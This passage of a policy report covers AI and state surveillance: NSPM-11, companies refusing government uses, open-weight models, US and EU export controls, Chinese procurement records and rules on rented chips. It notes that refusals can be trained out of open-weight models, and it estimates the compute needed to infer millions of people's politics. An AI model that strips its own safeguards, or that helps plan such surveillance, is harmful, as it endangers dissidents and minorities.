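On 5 June 2026, while both lawsuits were under way, Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or modify an AI system the military depends on without prior approval, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) explains that agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy.

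The first rule has a sound military purpose, which is to keep a supplier from switching off a system in the middle of a battle. But it would also stop a company from switching off a system after discovering that an agency was using it to persecute people. The rule may also be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's arrangement, in which the company runs and updates the safety software itself, depending on whether the Pentagon approves the updates in advance.

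NSPM-11 also forbids national security agencies to use AI to censor free speech or to conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that these limits are much weaker than the ones they replaced. President Biden's 2024 memorandum came with a framework that prohibited some uses and required extra scrutiny for others.

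*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, is less critical. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change, particularly in making human commanders accountable, but doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry it out. Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, notes that the memorandum leaves open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what counts as unlawful surveillance.

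Who decides what is lawful matters for targeting by affiliation because an earlier memorandum, NSPM-7, linked political violence to certain opinions. If the executive decides this for itself, it could treat a search for people with those opinions as a lawful counterterrorism inquiry. There is no evidence that the Pentagon has used any company's model this way.

### Models outside any company's control

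The contracts and account bans described so far assume that the company runs the model or at least has a relationship with the customer. With an open-weight model, neither is true. Liu and colleagues point out that restrictions in a company's service apply only there, while those trained into the model's parameters are present in every copy. But anyone who has the parameters can train the model further to remove its refusals.

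A police force can infer people's politics without the best model. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller open-weight model, performed about as well as GPT-4o. Companies' refusals therefore protect people better against tasks that only the strongest models can do, such as planning and running a large investigation without supervision. This protection weakens as open-weight models improve.

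The companies also change their policies. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and in 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to let its AI be used for certain kinds of surveillance. A government that is refused today may therefore get access later.

### Whether companies should refuse elected governments

One objection to refusals is that unelected executives should not decide what an elected government may do. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a vendor the military depends on should not keep control over lawful uses. Hall applies the objection to the models themselves. A request to "streamline content moderation" might come from an honest official or from a censor, and the model usually can't tell which. If it refuses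 whenever harm is possible, it becomes useless for most government work, and a company's guesses replace the judgement of courts and voters.

The objection is strongest against a company that could interfere with a system already in use, because the government already relies on it. It is much weaker against a company that states its terms before the sale. The government can then buy elsewhere, as the Pentagon did within hours, so the company has not overruled the government.

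The objection also depends heavily on the word "lawful". An elected Congress made it lawful for the Census Bureau to hand over names in 1942, and Hungary's elected parliament legalized face recognition at Pride in 2025. A supplier bound to allow all lawful uses would have had to help with both. Elections give a small minority little protection because it can be outvoted every time.

That doesn't make technology executives good guardians of minorities, because their companies want government contracts and the terms they negotiate are often secret. EFF supported Anthropic in court but objects to a system in which people's exposure to surveillance depends on private bargaining between the military and a company. It wants Congress to write the limits into law, and Nguyen wants Congress to codify the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance. A statute would bind the agency whichever supplier it chose,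 so the agency could not avoid the limit by switching companies. If a later Congress repealed the statute, the companies would again face the kind of pressure that Anthropic faced in February 2026.

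## Export controls on surveillance technology and computing power

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon signed with other AI companies. An export control applies to every seller in a country, so a foreign police force can't avoid it by going to another company there. It can also cover things that AI companies' usage policies do not, such as cameras, fingerprint systems and graphics cards.

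### How a control works

Most export controls require the seller to get a licence, and few ban exports outright. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence.

| What triggers the licence | Example | How a sale can escape |
|---|---|---|
| The item | Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods, software and technology | The item is too ordinary to be on the list |
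| The buyer | Entity List, which names foreign organisations | The buyer uses a subsidiary or a middleman |
| The use | Parts that the seller knows are for a weapons programme | The seller does not know, or does not ask |

Officials judge each application under a review policy. Under a "presumption of denial" they normally refuse it, while under a "case-by-case" policy they weigh the risks of the particular sale.

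American controls can also apply to goods made elsewhere. In June 2026 BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million over sales of sensors and software that two subsidiaries had produced in Germany. The sales needed American licences because the factories relied on American technology and Bosch knew the customer was the Chinese company Huawei, according to the law firm Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

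The oldest American controls on police equipment cover "crime-control" items, which include lie detectors and automated fingerprint systems. BIS generally looks favourably on these exports unless there is civil disorder in the destination country or a risk that someone will use the items to abuse human rights. In October 2020 it extended the human rights test to items it controls for other reasons, as it explained in the Federal Register. Congress had already gone further for China, suspending licences for crime-control exports there after the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

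### Human rights and the Entity List

In October 2019 BIS put Xinjiang's police bureaus on the Entity List, along with several of their suppliers, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. In March 2023 it amended its regulations to include protecting human rights as a reason for listing an organisation. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS described this as a longstanding position, which a US appeals court had upheld in 2022. The same rule added eleven organisations in China, Burma, Russia and Nicaragua. By July 2024 BIS had listed 103 organisations for human rights reasons.

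The five Chinese organisations in the 2023 rule were subsidiaries of Hikvision. BIS had to name them separately because a listing then bound only the organisations it named, so a listed company could buy through a subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS extended its controls to any foreign company at least half owned by listed ones. Less than two months later, during trade negotiations with China, it suspended this "Affiliates Rule" until 10 November 2026. In mid-2026 the law firm Miller Chevalier expected the rule to return on that date without further action, unless the talks led to another delay.

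### The 2024 proposal on police and facial recognition

In July 2024 BIS proposed rules much better suited to controlling police surveillance. Sellers would have needed a licence for anything on the Commerce Control List if they knew it was for a "foreign-security end user" in certain countries, including those under a US arms embargo, such as China. The term covered any body with authority to arrest, detain, monitor, search or use force, from national ministries to town police stations. It also covered contractors who do such work, as well as prisons, labour camps and some data centres. Ambulance and fire services were exempt. BIS would have applied a presumption of denial to sales that posed an unacceptable risk of enabling abuses.

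BIS also wanted to add two entries for facial recognition technology to the Commerce Control List. Exporters had warned against this kind of control when BIS asked for views in 2020, and half of the 22 respondents preferred controls on users and uses instead. Companies pointed out that carmakers were developing face recognition to identify authorised drivers, and that a technical definition can soon go out of date. These are good reasons to avoid a very broad item control, but a user control works only if the seller knows who will end up with the goods.

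BIS had not adopted the proposal when President Biden left office in January 2025. Miller Chevalier's survey of the agency's work up to mid-2026 lists no final version.

### The European clause

The EU's dual-use regulation of 2021 controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Article 5 covers cyber-surveillance items that are not on the EU's control list. A company needs authorisation to export such an item if its national authority warns it that the item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. A company that learns of such a purpose through its own checks must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require authorisation.

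The definition of a cyber-surveillance item covers only items specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information or telecommunication systems. This includes spyware and much of the equipment used to intercept internet traffic. Under the European Commission's 2024 guidelines, ordinary cameras filming public spaces do not qualify, and facial recognition qualifies only in some circumstances. Article 5 therefore applies much more readily to tools for reading a dissident's messages than to tools for identifying her at a rally.

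A French company's sales to Hong Kong show another gap. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, report that a subsidiary of Thales received more than $10 million in 2021 and 2023 for supplying Hong Kong's police with fingerprint and palm-print identification systems. Hong Kong's authorities had begun prosecuting opponents under a sweeping national security law in 2020. Article 5 probably would not apply because police do not take suspects' fingerprints covertly, but an American company selling the same kind of system would be dealing in crime-control items. Police also use fingerprints to investigate burglaries, and the contracts do not show that anyone used these systems against protesters. Thales did not respond to a request for comment.

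### A listing that changed a company

Sandvine, a Canadian company, made equipment that inspects internet traffic. In 2023 the research group Citizen Lab concluded that someone had used a Sandvine device in Egypt to try to put spyware on the phone of Ahmed Eltantawy, an opposition politician who planned to run for president. In February 2024 BIS added the company to the Entity List for supplying Egypt with technology used for censorship and surveillance. License applications for exports to Sandvine then faced a presumption of denial, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

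BIS took Sandvine off the list that October, citing reforms to its governance and business practices that would prevent misuse of its technology, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report. The company had promised to leave dozens of countries it did not consider democracies, including Egypt.

The Sandvine case is the best evidence that a listing can change how a surveillance company behaves, and the change took less than eight months. Sandvine was vulnerable because it depended on American technology and wanted customers in democracies. The effect on Egyptians is less certain, because equipment can keep working for some time after the supplier stops maintaining it, and Chinese companies such as Geedge sell similar devices.

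### A listing that did not

Hikvision has been on the Entity List since 2019 and is still a major supplier of Chinese surveillance equipment, according to Kondi's September 2026 report for the research group C4ADS. The list restricts Hikvision's purchases from American suppliers but not its sales. At least 100 American communities bought Chinese surveillance equipment, including from Hikvision and Dahua, according to IAPP's *Local governments purchase Chinese surveillance technology, raising privacy concerns*. Congress had banned only federal agencies from buying it.

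Axios' *Hikvision internal review found contracts targeted Uyghurs* (2023) describes a recording of a private company meeting about Hikvision's police contracts in Xinjiang. The company had known since at least 2020 that some were a "problem" because they included language about targeting Uyghurs as a group. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) reports that the company was still selling these cameras in August 2023, nearly four years after the listing. Hikvision had therefore not lost access to the American chips.

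Hikvision has little reason to reform as Sandvine did, because the Chinese state is its customer and uses the cameras to carry out state policy.

### What Chinese purchasing records show

For the September report, C4ADS reviewed roughly 347,000 government procurement records. Tatlow and Feng count about 166,000 from Inner Mongolia, 134,000 from Xinjiang, 42,000 from Tibet and 6,000 from Hong Kong. The Xinjiang total includes the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps (XPCC), a paramilitary organisation that runs cities, farms and schools there.

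*The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026) describes how C4ADS searched for surveillance contracts. C4ADS researchers compiled 165 Chinese terms, such as "facial recognition" and "big data", and flagged a record only if it contained at least two, because a single term could come from an order for school computers. The method flagged 368 contracts in Xinjiang, which is probably an undercount because the authorities may not publish their most sensitive contracts. For the same reason, C4ADS treats comparisons between regions as only indicative.

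The flagged contracts were spread across many suppliers. The three with the most contracts had 31 of the 368 between them (14, 10 and 7). One of the three suppliers was the Xinjiang branch of China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company. Police bureaus were the listed buyer in 55 contracts, or 15%. Kondi calls them the main buyers across the four regions, which can be true of the Xinjiang contracts only if many bodies split the other 85%. Even if a control stopped every sale to the police, most of the flagged contracts would go ahead.

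Kondi concludes that controls on named foreign manufacturers become less effective as China's own industry grows, and that governments also need tools aimed at distributors and end users. Most of the distributors are Chinese, chiefly the country's three largest telecoms companies. In *Digital Surveillance in Tibet*, Namgyal (2026) uses procurement records to examine two of them, China Mobile and China Telecom, and describes a highly integrated surveillance system in Tibet and neighbouring areas.

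The US Treasury bars Americans from trading China Telecom's shares, and the company cannot win US government contracts. These measures have little effect on its Xinjiang subsidiary, which has no listed shares, runs at least four data centres in the region and works for the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps (XPCC). *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026), a C4ADS report, recommends adding China Telecom and its provincial subsidiaries to the US Entity List, so that exporting American hardware and software to them would require a licence.

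Some equipment that police buy requires no foreign technology. Jamestown Foundation's *Xinjiang Security Expo Reflects the Limits of U.S. Sanctions* describes a Chinese supplier of DNA and drug testing equipment that also sells an "interrogation chair", which human rights experts call a torture device.

### American technology in Chinese policing

In September 2025 the Associated Press reported, based on leaked emails, internal documents and procurement records, that American companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance state. IBM had worked with Huadi, a Chinese defence contractor, to design a national policing system. Landasoft, a former IBM agent, based a predictive policing platform in Xinjiang on a copy of IBM's police analysis software. Dell and its then subsidiary VMware sold storage equipment and cloud software to police in Xinjiang and Tibet, or to their suppliers,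 as late as 2022.

The companies that replied said they had complied with all laws and export controls. IBM said it had prohibited sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and that any misuse of older systems was outside its control. Nvidia said it did not make surveillance systems or work with Chinese police.

If the companies are right that they complied, the law allowed much of what the Associated Press found. The Landasoft case also shows why controlling software after it has been exported achieves little. BIS can require a licence for the next sale, but it cannot take back a version that a Chinese company has learned to make for itself. But hardware ages and breaks, so controls on parts and maintenance still have some effect on systems already in use.

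Haver found in *The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System* that police in China regularly acquire American technology. The legal routes include trade fairs, agents, distributors and the Chinese subsidiaries of American firms, according to Radio Free Asia's *China buys up US technology to keep tabs on its citizens*. Chinese companies have also bought some American firms.

A school in Xinjiang shows how little technology a surveillance system needs. In October 2024 the Yanqi Vocational Technical School, which the XPCC operates, ordered a "Smart Campus" system for about $113,000. Fifteen Hikvision terminals control the cafeteria and the entrances to buildings. Each can store 50,000 faces and identify one in under 0.2 seconds. If a student breaks curfew, the system sends an alert with a photograph. The specification called for ten ASUS desktop computers with Intel processors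 and Nvidia gaming cards to process the faces. (Critics describe vocational schools in the region as places of indoctrination and forced assimilation.)

Kondi notes that these chips fall below the performance threshold for controls on AI chips. The buyer could still have triggered a licence requirement, because BIS had put the XPCC on the Entity List in 2021. But the cards are consumer goods that pass through wholesalers and computer makers, and their manufacturer would have no reason to know about a school in Yanqi. The 2024 proposal had the same weakness because it also depended on the seller's knowledge.

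Kondi recommends mandatory post-shipment checks on technology sent to regions with documented atrocities, and clearer liability for exporters whose products reach military or intelligence bodies. Checks might work for servers, which companies buy in large orders and install in known buildings. They would be very hard to do for gaming cards, and the Chinese government would have to let inspectors in.

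Chinese buyers still ask for American parts even though their government wants them to use domestic ones. Kondi suggests this is because new systems have to work with old ones, American products remain the industry standard, and buyers may expect looser rules or successful smuggling. So domestic substitutes are available for much of this work but are not yet as convenient. Controls can raise costs while Chinese buyers switch to domestic parts, but they also give those buyers a reason to switch sooner.

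### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China. A Chinese company could avoid the restriction by renting time on the same chips in a data centre abroad. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to prevent this, and the rule took effect on publication.

Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Data centres that already sell such access must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue, or face export restrictions. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence, unless they are for companies with American parents that meet reporting requirements, because BIS thinks the risk of diversion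 there is unusually high. BIS put seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List over suspected diversion, including a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's stated aim is to stop foreign rivals from training and running advanced models for military and intelligence purposes. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists weapons, cyber-espionage, cyber-disruption, theft of algorithms and disinformation as examples. It does not list surveillance of a country's own population, though "intelligence-related activities" could include it.

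Most of the surveillance this report has described would run without such chips. For example, searching for a face in a database of 26 million people, roughly the population of Xinjiang, takes about 53 billion multiplications if each face is a list of 2,048 numbers. A gaming card can do several trillion a second. At one byte per number, the database takes up about 53 gigabytes, which ten cards with 8 gigabytes of memory each could hold. Converting live video into those lists takes far more computation, which grows with the number of cameras, but police can spread it over many cheap processors, as the school in Yanqi did.

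Inferring people's politics from text takes more computing power but is still feasible. Llama-3.1-8B, the small open-weight model that did this about as well as GPT-4o for Reddit users, can run in compressed form on a single gaming card. If a card processes 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second and the police have 2,000 tokens from each of 10 million people, one card would need about 116 days and a hundred would need 28 hours. A hundred cards cost about $30,000, not including the computers to house them.

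BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, because it does not think they pose the same national security threat. The exemption matters more for targeting by affiliation, because a recommender can end up ordering users by their politics, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found. A government that can compel a platform to hand over data could ask for that ordering.

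The rule could do more against systems that need large models. The best evidence for this is that Geedge's researchers complained of a shortage of advanced processors in 2024. The American controls had begun two years earlier and may have caused the shortage. But research teams everywhere complain about a shortage of chips, and a limited budget or competition from other Chinese laboratories could have had the same effect. If the controls caused the shortage, they slowed an experiment in prediction but did not affect the alerts about SIM cards and locations.

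The United States has also loosened some controls. In January 2026 it replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of some advanced chips to China. Kondi cites a Bloomberg finding that Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in data centres in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai. These were plans, and that many chips would mostly serve customers elsewhere in China. But a police force that lacked computing power could use a small part of this commercial supply.

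### Controls on models

A government can also control the export of AI models themselves. BIS tried this in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for sending the parameters of certain powerful models abroad. The incoming Trump administration never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it.

The AI Diffusion Rule excluded published parameters, so it would not have covered open-weight models. A control of this kind cannot stop a police force from using a model it has already downloaded to sort people by party. It could make a difference for work that only the strongest closed models do well, such as identifying thousands of pseudonymous writers with AI agents. But a customer can use a closed model over the internet without receiving its parameters. To prevent such use, the government would have to control access to the service, and the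 company would have to verify who its customers are.

### Personal data and a government's own use

Export controls cover goods, software and technical knowledge, but generally not personal data. A broker that sells the locations of phones in Cairo to an Egyptian agency would not normally need a BIS licence, even though the data may be more useful than a camera for finding dissidents.

The United States has begun to restrict data sales by other means. A 2024 law bars data brokers from transferring Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. A Justice Department programme that took effect in April 2025 restricts bulk transfers to those four countries, Cuba and Venezuela, including the locations of more than 1,000 devices. Both measures protect people in the United States, so they do not cover a broker's data on people in Egypt,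 for example. They also do not stop American agencies from buying data on Americans.

Export controls do not restrict how a state uses technology at home. American export rules do not affect whether ICE uses Palantir's systems, and a European rule on sales to Hungary's neighbours would not stop Hungarian police from scanning a Pride march. Governments that grant licences may also have other priorities. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule during trade talks, which benefited Hikvision's unlisted subsidiaries even though the talks did not concern the people their cameras film.
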